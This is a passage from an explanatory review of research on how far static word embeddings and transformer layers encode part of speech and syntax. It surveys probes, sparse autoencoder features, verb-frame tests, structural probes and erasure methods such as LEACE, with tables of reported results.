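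Accuracy was above 0.9 in nearly every layer of the English models, and selectivity in the later layers was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. At the earliest point in each model, selectivity for a linear probe ranged from 0.02 to 0.35. Li and Subramani don't specify whether this point is the embedding table, but it is the closest they come to static embeddings. The table below adds the accuracy on random labels, which is the reported accuracy minus selectivity.

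| Model | Entries per vector | Inflection | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 0.934 | 0.586 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 0.929 | 0.640 | 0.289 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.131 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.897 | 0.769 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.041 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.017 |

The probe predicts inflection about as accurately from Pythia's early vectors as from BERT's, so the results don't show that Pythia's contain less grammar. The difference is that the probe can memorise more with Pythia's vectors, which have 4,096 entries. A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels for about as many words as a vector has entries. The English data contain 11,720 different word forms, and the most common ones make up much of the text, so memorising labels for about 4,096 forms can cover much of it.

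Selectivity rises in later layers for much the same reason. Halfway through Pythia 6.9B, accuracy on inflection is 0.974, only three points higher than at the start, but accuracy on random labels has fallen from 0.925 to 0.558. That fall accounts for almost all of the rise in selectivity. It happens because words are harder to recognise when their vectors vary with the sentence.

The probes made most of their errors on rare forms. Averaged over BERT Base's layers, a linear probe identified 97% of singular nouns but only 76% of superlatives such as "largest", which make up 0.5% of the data. This fits memorisation, but it would also happen if the probe were learning a general rule for superlatives and needed more examples.

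#### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how a model's vectors encode part of speech. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's vectors by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each has a recognisable meaning. The autoencoder had 131,072 features, while each Llama 3 8B vector has 4,096 numbers. Most of the experiments used layer 30, close to the output.

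If the model had one feature for nouns and another for verbs, a single feature would be enough to identify each tag. Bondielli and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. For each tag, they counted how many of the probe's most heavily weighted features were needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the tag's occurrences. It took 34 features for nouns, 60 for proper nouns and 16 for adpositions, the class that includes prepositions. Together, the groups for all 17 tags contained 498 different features, and a classifier limited to those was about as accurate as one that used every feature.

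The groups are often active on words with other tags. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", the group for a word's own tag was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of the active groups matched the word's tag. The features for adjectives, for instance, are often active on nouns. Some classes of function words have small groups, but Bondielli and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of a more abstract category. A class with few words needs only a few features, even if each feature responds to a single word.

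These features describe a late layer, but the study also tested Llama's embedding table. A probe on the static embeddings labelled 88% of words correctly, the same as a probe on the autoencoder's features. A probe on layer 30's full vectors reached 92%. So 30 layers of context raised accuracy by only four percentage points, which agrees with Pimentel and colleagues' finding that most of the information about part of speech is in the word itself.

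Llama splits many words into several tokens, which complicates the comparison. Bondielli and colleagues used the vector of the first piece. If the tokenizer splits a word into a stem and "ing", the probe on static embeddings never receives the ending. The probe on layer 30 doesn't receive it either, because Llama processes text from left to right and later pieces can't influence the first one's vector. Li and Subramani used the last piece instead, which may give the probe the ending directly and make inflection look easier to read from the early vectors than it is from whole-word tokens.

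On the autoencoder's features, the probe reached 88% accuracy with real tags and 54% in a control with random labels. Bondielli and colleagues infer that word identity plays only a minor role. The gap suggests that the probe does more than memorise words. But 54% is far above chance for 17 tags, so the training and test data must have shared many words. The study reports no such control for the embedding table, so the 88% accuracy for static embeddings could still involve a good deal of memorisation. A test on held-out words would show how much of that accuracy depends on similarities between the vectors.

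## What does part of speech leave out of syntax?

Swapping the nouns in "The dog chased the cat" reverses who chased whom but doesn't change any word's static embedding. Any calculation that ignores the order of the vectors, such as adding them up, therefore gives the same result for both sentences, however much information each vector contains.

The words alone often allow a good guess at who did what, though. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", most people would assume that the chef did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects, using 1,728 nouns from annotated sentences. A probe on static embeddings can at best learn each noun's typical role. This probe correctly predicted the role of most nouns in real sentences. For the nouns it got wrong, probes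 on BERT's contextual representations became accurate only after the middle layers.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's higher layers, the probes usually identified the roles correctly in both versions. The two versions contain the same words, so the vectors in those layers must depend on word order. A noun's approximate position in the sentence isn't enough to identify its role. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places and trained new probes on them, accuracy on nouns in untypical roles was close to chance.

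### Tags in order

Now suppose we keep the word order but replace every word with its part of speech. From the tags for "The dog chased the cat", we can guess that the first noun is the subject, but other sentences remain ambiguous. The phrases "ate pizza with a fork" and "ate pizza with some cheese", adapted from an example in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, have the same tags: verb, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. But "fork" depends on "ate", because the fork is what someone ate with, while "cheese" depends on "pizza", because the cheese is on the pizza. A program that receives only the tags has to give both phrases the same structure, so it will get at least one wrong.

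In *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, Collins and Brooks measured how much the words help with such choices. They used 3,097 phrases from the Wall Street Journal, each reduced to a verb, a noun, a preposition and a second noun, such as "joined board as director".

| Information used | Correct attachments (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always attach to the noun) | 59.0 |
| The preposition | 72.2 |
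| All four words | 84.5 |
| Human experts, four words | 88.2 |
| Human experts, whole sentence | 93.2 |

All the phrases have the same four coarse tags, so a method that uses only those tags can't exceed 59.0% accuracy. Collins and Brooks reached 84.5% by counting how often the same words had attached to the verb or the noun in 20,801 training phrases. About 95% of the test phrases did not appear in the training data, so the method usually relied on counts for two or three of the words, always including the preposition.

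Attachment is especially hard to work out from part of speech alone. Across all the links in a text, *Notes About a More Aware Dependency Parser* (2015) reports that a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) loses a little more than 6% accuracy if it can't see the words. The sequence of tags therefore determines much of the structure, but not all of it.

### What the examples prove

The embedding of "pizza" is the same in both phrases, so it can't encode that "pizza" has a dependent in one but not the other. Any static embedding can encode a word's general behaviour, but not its links to other words in a particular sentence.

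Neither example shows that a sequence of static embeddings lacks this information. If every token has a different vector, the sequence of vectors determines the text. A language model receives this sequence as input and computes everything it represents about who chased whom from the static embeddings and their positions. The argument limits what we can conclude from single rows of an embedding table, not what the whole model can represent.

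The pizza example also concerns tags, and embeddings contain more than tags. The vector for "fork" may reflect that people eat with forks. In *Ontology-Aware Token Embeddings for Prepositional Phrase Attachment*, Dasigi, Ammar and colleagues (2017) gave a neural network the static GloVe vectors of the preposition, its noun and all the words the phrase might attach to, in their original order. After training, it chose the right word 84.3% of the time. That is only slightly better than always choosing the word closest to the preposition, which *Embedding Syntax and Semantics of Prepositions via Tensor Decomposition* (2018) reports is correct in 81.7% of cases on what appears to be the same test set.

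Dasigi and colleagues raised accuracy to 89.7% using vectors that changed with context, but these also drew on WordNet. An older system with static vectors reached 88.7% using WordNet, VerbNet and other grammatical information. Static vectors therefore don't prevent a network from choosing the right attachment, as long as it can combine them.

### Grammar stored with words

The argument so far treats syntax as separate from the words, but in lexicalist theories, much of grammar is stored in the entries for individual words. A verb's entry, for example, specifies its frames, the sentence patterns in which it can appear. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* (Kann, Warstadt and colleagues, 2018) points out that verbs with similar meanings can have different frames. One can spray water on plants or spray plants with water. One can pour lemonade into a pitcher,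 but not "pour the pitcher with lemonade".

An entry can also list everything that a word combines with. The entry for "slept" might specify that it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its left, and the entry for "chased" that it also needs a noun phrase on its right. With entries this detailed, a grammar needs only a few general rules for combining words. *A logical word embedding for learning grammar* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns such entries as vectors. After learning from 100 artificial sentences, the algorithm had encoded "always" and "never" as modifiers of sentences but "seldom" and "often" as modifiers of noun phrases, because both analyses fit the data. Words with the same part of speech can therefore have different entries.

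A static embedding could hold a verb's frames, because the list of frames is the same in every sentence. Training provides some evidence about them, since "the" often follows "chased" but seldom follows "slept". Frames that involve more distant words, such as the "with" in "sprayed the plants with water", should be harder to learn from a narrow window. Even a complete list of frames would show only that "chased" takes an object, not which words are its object in a particular sentence.

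Construction grammar, another family of theories, also includes stored patterns larger than a word. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "He fought his way to the top". "Fought" does not normally describe movement, so the idea of movement comes from the pattern as a whole. An embedding table has no row for such a pattern, so the vectors for "way" and for verbs often used in the pattern could reflect it only indirectly.

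#### Tests of verb frames

Kann and colleagues tested whether static embeddings contain information about the frames of 515 English verbs. They trained a small neural network to predict from a verb's vector whether the verb permits a frame, then tested it on verbs that were not in its training data. The score is a correlation, where 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the right answers and 1 means they are perfect. The static embeddings in the table come from a small language model trained on 100 million words. The scores for BERT come from a later study, *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022).

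| Example of the frame | Static embeddings | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| The vase dropped. | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Liz gave a gift to the boy. | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Liz gave the boy a gift. | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Sue loaded the truck with wood. | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Sue loaded wood onto the truck. | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| There remained fear in my mind. | 0.46 | 1.00 |

GloVe vectors scored 0.59 on the frame in "loaded the truck with wood" but 0 on both frames with "gave", because the network predicted "no" for every verb in those two frames. Kann and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples, so the zeros don't show that the vectors lack the information.

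The correlations for static embeddings are weak to moderate, but part of speech can't explain them, since all the words are verbs. Meaning could explain some of them, because verbs for covering a surface tend to share frames. It could also explain the correlation between Pythia's embedding table and VerbNet's verb classes.

BERT's near-perfect scores are hard to compare with these. Yi and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors for each verb over grammatical example sentences, so "poured" never occurred in a frame it doesn't permit, while "sprayed" occurred in both of its frames. The probe may have detected which sentences went into the average rather than what BERT had stored about the verb. A control with random labels can't reveal this problem, because random labels are unrelated to the sentences. Yi and colleagues found only modest improvements over Kann and colleagues' results when they used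 the static embeddings of BERT and three similar models.

### Adding embeddings to a parser

If embeddings contain much syntax beyond parts of speech, they should improve a parser that already learns parts of speech from annotated sentences. *How much do word embeddings encode about syntax?* (Andreas and Klein, 2014) tested this with a parser that groups words into nested phrases. During training, the parser splits the usual part-of-speech tags into finer ones, for example by separating articles from words like "this".

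They tried three ways of using embeddings:

- replacing an unknown word with its nearest known neighbour, such as "hey" with "hello"
- sharing statistics between words with similar vectors, such as first names
- giving the parser the entries of the vectors directly

The third method never beat the ordinary parser. The table shows F-scores on Wall Street Journal text for the other two methods combined.

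| Annotated training sentences | Without embeddings | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 72.02 | 72.43 |
| 3,000 | 84.09 | 84.36 |
| 39,832 | 90.70 | 90.11 |

Andreas and Klein concluded that the embeddings contained some useful syntactic information, but that their parser could learn it from a small number of annotated sentences. Other researchers had found that embeddings helped dependency parsers. Andreas and Klein suggested that embeddings provide a level of abstraction that their own parser already got from part-of-speech tags.

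This fits the idea that the embeddings mainly contributed word classes, but it doesn't show that they contained nothing else. The parser could also learn the frames of common verbs from its training sentences, which would make any frame information in the embeddings redundant too. The embeddings had only 50 dimensions, so the result may not apply to the much larger tables of current language models.

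### Recovering sentence trees

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the links in a sentence can be recovered from the distances between its word vectors. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "chased" are one link apart, "dog" and "cat" are two apart, and the two occurrences of "the" are four apart. With hᵢ for the vector of word i, their structural probe learns a matrix B such that

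|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The matrix can stretch some directions and ignore others, but it must be the same for every sentence. A program then joins all the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction.

Static embeddings can't succeed at this task because both occurrences of "the" have the same vector. The predicted distance between them is therefore 0 for any B, although the correct distance is 4. Both are also the same predicted distance from "dog", so the probe's output doesn't show which one belongs to it.

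| Vectors | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, static | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| ELMo, static, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Static embeddings score lower than a baseline that links neighbouring words, partly because they contain no information about position. Adding an untrained network that mixes in the surrounding words raises their score from 26.8% to 59.8%. So only 17 of the 50 points between ELMo's static embeddings and its first contextual layer come from what that layer learned in training.

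The last column comes from a second probe, which predicts how many links separate each word from the root. With static embeddings, it finds the root in more than half of all sentences. This task suits static embeddings better because a word's part of speech helps predict its depth. The root is usually a verb, and determiners rarely have dependents.

Even a perfect score for identifying which words are linked would not show that a model represents who chased whom. "Dog" and "cat" are both one link from "chased" in "The dog chased the cat" and in "The cat chased the dog". The structural probe doesn't use the labels "subject" and "object", so its target tree is the same for both sentences.

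### Nonsense words

A probe might also recover links from the meanings of words, without using grammar. If a sentence contains "chef", "chopped" and "onion", it is easy to guess which words belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, made such guesses harder by replacing many words in English test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical form. "The dog chases the cat" might become "The blick drims the vosk". The correct tree stays the same, and a reader can still work it out.

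They trained a structural probe and a probe that learned to predict the correct tree directly. Both were trained on normal sentences and tested on the nonsense ones, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The second probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. With BERT, the share of links it recovered was still 20.4 points higher than with static fastText vectors and position information.

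The structural probe did less well. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and correct distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for linking neighbouring words.

The probes had evidently relied on familiar words as well as on structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models represent, since the probes had not been trained on nonsense sentences. The nonsense words were also presumably new to the models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still considers it unclear whether structural probes detect abstract syntax or other statistical patterns.

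### Sentence constructions in BERT

Liu and Wu's study of BERT seems to show grammatical information appearing suddenly in the layers. They collected 800 sentences from fiction, with 200 for each of four constructions:

| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red. |
| Caused motion | He pushed the cart into the garage. |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book. |
| Way | He fought his way to the top. |

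A linear probe predicted the construction from the vector of a single word, such as the verb or the object. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probe's accuracy was near 25% in layer 1 and above 90% in layer 2 for every kind of word tested.

The near-chance result seems to come from BERT's first contextual layer, not from its static embeddings. Liu and Wu describe the vectors in layer 1 as contextual, and elsewhere in the study they number the input embeddings as layer 0. If so, the result does not show that static embeddings lack the information about constructions that contextual representations contain.

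An accuracy near 25% for objects is also odd for either kind of vector, and suggests a problem with the analysis. Every sentence in the Way group contains "way", which Liu and Wu describe as its object. A probe that recognised "way" and guessed among the other three constructions would be right for all 200 Way sentences and about 200 of the remaining 600, an accuracy of 50%. The static embedding of "way" is enough for this, and so is the first contextual layer unless it loses the word's identity.

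The jump to 90% is not clear evidence of abstract grammar either, because particular words often indicate the construction. Liu and Wu found their examples by searching for patterns of words and tags. The search for Way sentences required a possessive, such as "his", followed by "way". The searches for resultatives required an adjective, and many ditransitives had a pronoun after the verb. A classifier given each sentence's words in random order could probably identify many of the constructions, but Liu and Wu report no such control. By layer 2, each word's vector may simply contain more information about which other words are in the sentence.

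A harder test would use pairs such as "Liz threw the boy a ball" and "Liz threw a ball to the boy", which have nearly the same words but belong to different constructions. The probe could still separate these by the presence of "to", unless the ditransitive sentences also contained that word in another role, as in "Liz threw the boy a ball to catch".

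## Does a language model use the category information in its embeddings?

A probe can read information from a model's vectors that the model does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from the last layer of BERT. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But when the researchers erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Earlier layers may have used the phrase boundaries, but the final step did not depend on them.

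To find out whether a model uses the part-of-speech information in its embeddings, researchers have to change that information, ideally without changing anything else in the vectors, and see whether the model's predictions change. They also need a control, such as an equally large edit unrelated to part of speech, because almost any damage to a network makes its predictions worse.

### Raising every noun at once

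The output table is the most obvious place where shared category information could help. A model scores token i by the dot product uᵢ · h of its output embedding and the context vector. Suppose every noun's output embedding contains the same vector g, which has length 1, and that everything else in the table is at right angles to g:

uᵢ = g + rᵢ for nouns, and uᵢ = rᵢ for other tokens

If the layers add 2g to the context vector, each noun's score becomes

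uᵢ · (h + 2g) = uᵢ · h + 2

and the other scores stay the same. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each noun's odds against any non-noun rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds between two nouns don't change. If nouns had a combined probability of 30%, they now have 76%. "Dog" goes from 2% to 5.1% and "cat" from 1% to 2.5%, while a verb at 2% drops to 0.7%. The model can therefore favour nouns in general without changing which nouns it prefers.

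If the noun embeddings were unrelated, almost no change to the context vector could raise the scores of 10,000 nouns by exactly 2, because a vector with 768 entries would have to satisfy 10,000 equations. Real embedding tables presumably contain only an approximate version of g, with more of it in some nouns than in others.

If a linear probe on the output table works on new nouns, it has found a similar direction. The layers could use that direction too, but the probe doesn't show that they do. Jian and Manning (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Humans and transformer LMs*. They tracked GPT-2 small's predictions during training and found that behaviour shared by a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to individual words. This would make sense if the model first learned to raise or lower the probability of whole classes, but they measured predictions, not embeddings.

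### Teaching BERT an invented word

Someone who hears "I saw a blick" can immediately say "the blick jumped", because the first sentence shows that "blick" is a noun. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BERT-large can generalise in this way. BERT's vocabulary includes 1,000 unused tokens whose embeddings still have their random starting values. Kim and Smolensky used two of these at a time as invented words, here called w1 and w2, and gave each a single sentence that reveals its category:

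- A w1 needs two people. (noun)
- She w2 at the group. (verb)

The two sentences have the same length, with the invented word in the same position. Kim and Smolensky trained BERT on them using its usual task of filling in missing words, but changed only the embeddings of w1 and w2. They then compared the probabilities BERT gave the two words in new sentences. The probability should be higher for w1 in "sitting in the ___" and for w2 in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". For each pair of categories, they used 200 sentences to decide when to stop training and another 200 for the test.

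In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) repeated the training and tracked the new embeddings as they changed, plotting them in two dimensions alongside 500 unambiguous words from each category. Wherever an invented noun started, it moved towards the known nouns. Invented verbs, adjectives and adverbs likewise moved towards known words of their own category.

Misra and Kim then skipped the training. They picked random points in a category's region of the plot, converted each point back into a full embedding, and assigned it to a new token. They made 20 such tokens per category and ran them through Kim and Smolensky's test, where guessing would give 50%.

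| Categories | Trained on one sentence per word (%) | Sampled from the category's region, no training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3 | 89 |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2 | 93 |

These results are stronger evidence of an abstract category than clustering is. Known nouns may cluster because each has occurred in thousands of similar contexts, and the model might not use that similarity. An invented word has occurred in only one sentence, and training could change only its embedding. For w1 to fit a new noun position, the context vectors that BERT's unchanged layers produce for the training position and the new one must have something in common. The method also uses no separate classifier, which could have learned the categories itself.

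The generalisation was far from perfect. After training, BERT had difficulty telling nouns from adverbs, and when the choice was between adjectives and adverbs, it was correct in only 60.6% of the adjective sentences. It also learned slowly, needing an average of 51 passes over the same two sentences at a very high learning rate, whereas a person often needs to hear a new word only once. The result also depended on 200 further sentences, which were used to decide when to stop training.

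Kim and Smolensky also pointed out that BERT could succeed by analogy with a single known word, without having a general category. This is less likely because sampled embeddings from all over a category's region worked. The sampled embeddings also separated nouns and adverbs well, which suggests that the poor result for those categories came from learning from one sentence.

In these tests, the invented word appeared only as a candidate for the gap. The results therefore show that BERT can use category information to predict a missing word, but not that it uses the category of a word in its input.

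### Editing the tables of newer models

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested whether models use information about grammatical number in their embeddings. The Penn tagset separates singular and plural nouns, while coarser tagsets group them together. They used two Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text and use the same embedding table for input and output. They added one token for an imaginary creature and another for several such creatures, then trained only the two new embeddings on 30 examples.

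In one version, the text showed whether the new noun was singular or plural, as in "The wug shook its tail". In the other, the captions were the same for both words, and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or more. The models were then given sentences with the new nouns as subjects and had to rank the right verb higher, such as "jump" over "jumps" after "The tiny wugs". Both models did worse than with real nouns but better than chance, even with three other nouns between the subject and the verb.

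The new embeddings again moved towards known words of the right kind, and they moved further with pictures than with text. Along the line from the average plural noun to the average singular noun, the singular word moved 0.164 towards the singular end with pictures and 0.088 with text. The plural word moved 0.118 towards the plural end with pictures and 0.051 with text.

Before adding the new nouns, Studdiford and Misra had found edits to the models' internal vectors that switched the models' preference between singular and plural verbs. The same edits generally switched the preference after new nouns too, so the layers seem to process new and real nouns in similar ways. They found no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and those learned from text.

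*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) shows that the layers of another transformer do depend on trained embeddings. In the sixth layer, nouns with untrained embeddings had almost identical vectors, with an average cosine of 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Giving the untrained nouns the embeddings of trained ones lowered their average cosine to 0.735.

#### Changing one direction

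In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) edited embeddings even more precisely. They studied how small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the next word. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "banana" and "apple". It correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university". After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier trained on the edited embeddings did no better than chance in cross-validation.

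They then created 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words. From each embedding z they removed whatever lay along d, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd

They put the result in the row of an otherwise unused token and had the models translate a Chinese sentence containing that token into English. As α moved from the average for words starting with a consonant to the average for words starting with a vowel, the article the models were more likely to use changed from "a" to "an". Changing a similar direction in the late layers, at the point where the model produces the article, switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases.

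The direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect when the models had to identify whether the invented word began with a vowel sound. A model can therefore use a direction for one task and hardly use it for another. These models use the same embedding table for input and output, so the edit changes both how they process the token and how they predict it.

The same method could test whether a model uses part-of-speech information, by varying only the part of an invented word's embedding that separates nouns from verbs. The information about "a" and "an" is unusually concentrated, so a test for part of speech might need to vary more than one direction.

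### Erasing part of speech

Another approach is to remove part of speech from a model's vectors and measure the damage. Elazar and colleagues did this with the vectors from BERT's last layer:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict part of speech from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common tag.
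4. Give the edited vectors to the output table and measure how often BERT predicts the right word.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They ran the test with the target word visible in the input and with it masked. The visible version is easy because BERT only has to reproduce a word it was given, whereas in the masked version it has to work out the word from context.

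| Erased from the last layer | Accuracy, word visible (%) | Accuracy, word masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 57.0 |
| Random directions | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 61.9 | 33.3 |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than erasing random directions. For these edits, Elazar and colleagues treat the embedding table as the only step after the last layer. If P is the operation that removes the directions, then

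(Ph) · uᵢ = h · (Puᵢ)

so removing directions from the context vector changes the scores exactly as removing them from every output embedding would. Without those directions, the model can no longer raise the scores of all nouns or all determiners together.

The damage was much greater for function words than for content words. The table shows the accuracy for masked words.

| Part of speech | Nothing erased (%) | Random directions erased (%) | Part of speech erased (%) |
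|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| Verbs | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Determiners | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunctions | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |

BERT often replaced function words with content words, changing "and" to "rotate" and "of" to "say" in some sentences. The difference between the classes is partly due to their size. English has few determiners, so knowing that the next word is a determiner leaves only a few options, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

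#### What else did the erasure remove?

The method removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors in the visible test, and 240 in the masked test, to erase only 12 tags. The classifiers use anything that helps predict the tag, including word frequency and meaning, so the edit can remove those too. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by supplying the correct tags and retraining the output step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for visible words and 66.5% for masked ones. The masked result is higher than BERT's original 57.0% because the correct tag is a hint about the hidden word that BERT doesn't normally receive. The recovery could therefore hide the loss of other information.

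*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, based on the theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than ignoring the vectors if and only if every class has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. In the invented example of medical and cooking words, the average noun is at (5, 0) and the average verb at (5, 1). LEACE would change every word's second entry to 0.5 and leave the first entry, which encodes the topic, unchanged. To erase 18 tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for the older method.

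In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment on BERT with visible words. They compared the older method with LEACE and with mean projection. For each tag, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that tag.

| Method | 12 tags erased (%) | Random control (%) | 45 tags erased (%) | Random control (%) |
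|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 73.0 | 90.2 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

Erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from the original 94.1% by 21 points with the older method, but by only 4 points with LEACE. Most of the drop in the original experiment therefore probably came from removing other information along with the tags. With 45 tags, the older method lowered accuracy less than its random control did, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those tags. LEACE does give such evidence, because it lowered accuracy by 23 points and its control had almost no effect. Accuracy again fell most on function words. Erasing the 12 tags with LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and barely changed it on nouns and verbs, though the percentages suggest that some classes had only a few dozen test words.

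Even a perfect linear erasure may remove more than part of speech. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, averaged a model's contextual representations for each word in each grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, and divided the average into parts:

"walk" as a verb = overall average + part for "walk" + part for verbs + remainder

In six language models, the word and class parts were nearly at right angles, so one could in principle remove the class part and keep the word part. But the remainder, which is specific to a word in a particular class, such as "walk" as a verb, grew from layer to layer and contained further information about both the word and the class. Erasing all the class information would therefore also erase some information about individual words.

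### Rebuilding the information in later layers

If researchers erase part of speech from an early layer, later layers can sometimes recover it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the erasure. When the target word was masked and the tags were erased from the second layer, probes on later layers were 33% to 42% accurate, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Later layers may be able to recover a visible word's part of speech from the word's identity, which the erasure leaves largely intact.

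Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured how far word identity persists through the layers of recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each layer, they trained a linear map from a token's vector to the space of the input embeddings, then checked whether the result was closest to that token's own input embedding. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. A token's static embedding, along with any part-of-speech information it contains, therefore remains easy to recover through much of the early layers, but the probes don't show that the models use that information.

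Word identity also continues to affect comparisons between whole sentences. "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" has almost the same words as "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", but a different meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found that even in the upper layers, models often gave such pairs more similar representations than pairs with the same meaning but different wording.

The layer that appears to matter most also depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* tested BERT one layer at a time with visible words. Its own method had little effect before layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11, while the older method did the most damage at layer 6.

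#### Erasing it from every layer

The *LEACE* study also erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer of several LLaMA and Pythia models, to stop later layers from rebuilding it. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text from the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column is for predictions based only on how common each token is.

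| Model | Nothing erased | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The study takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. But the results for Pythia 12B suggest that the loss overstates this reliance. After the erasure, the model did worse than a method that ignores the context. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make the context worse than useless, so the edits must also have disrupted other computations, perhaps by giving the layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

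The random control doesn't rule this out. A few random directions usually contain little of the variation between vectors, while the directions that separate function words from content words may contain a lot, including differences in frequency. A stricter control would erase another property, such as topic, that divides words into equally distinct groups.

The first of these edits changes the static embeddings as they enter the first layer. But the procedure also edits every later layer, so it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the embedding table. Erasing part of speech from the input table alone would measure the table's contribution separately. A small effect would still be hard to interpret, because the layers could recover each word's part of speech from its identity.
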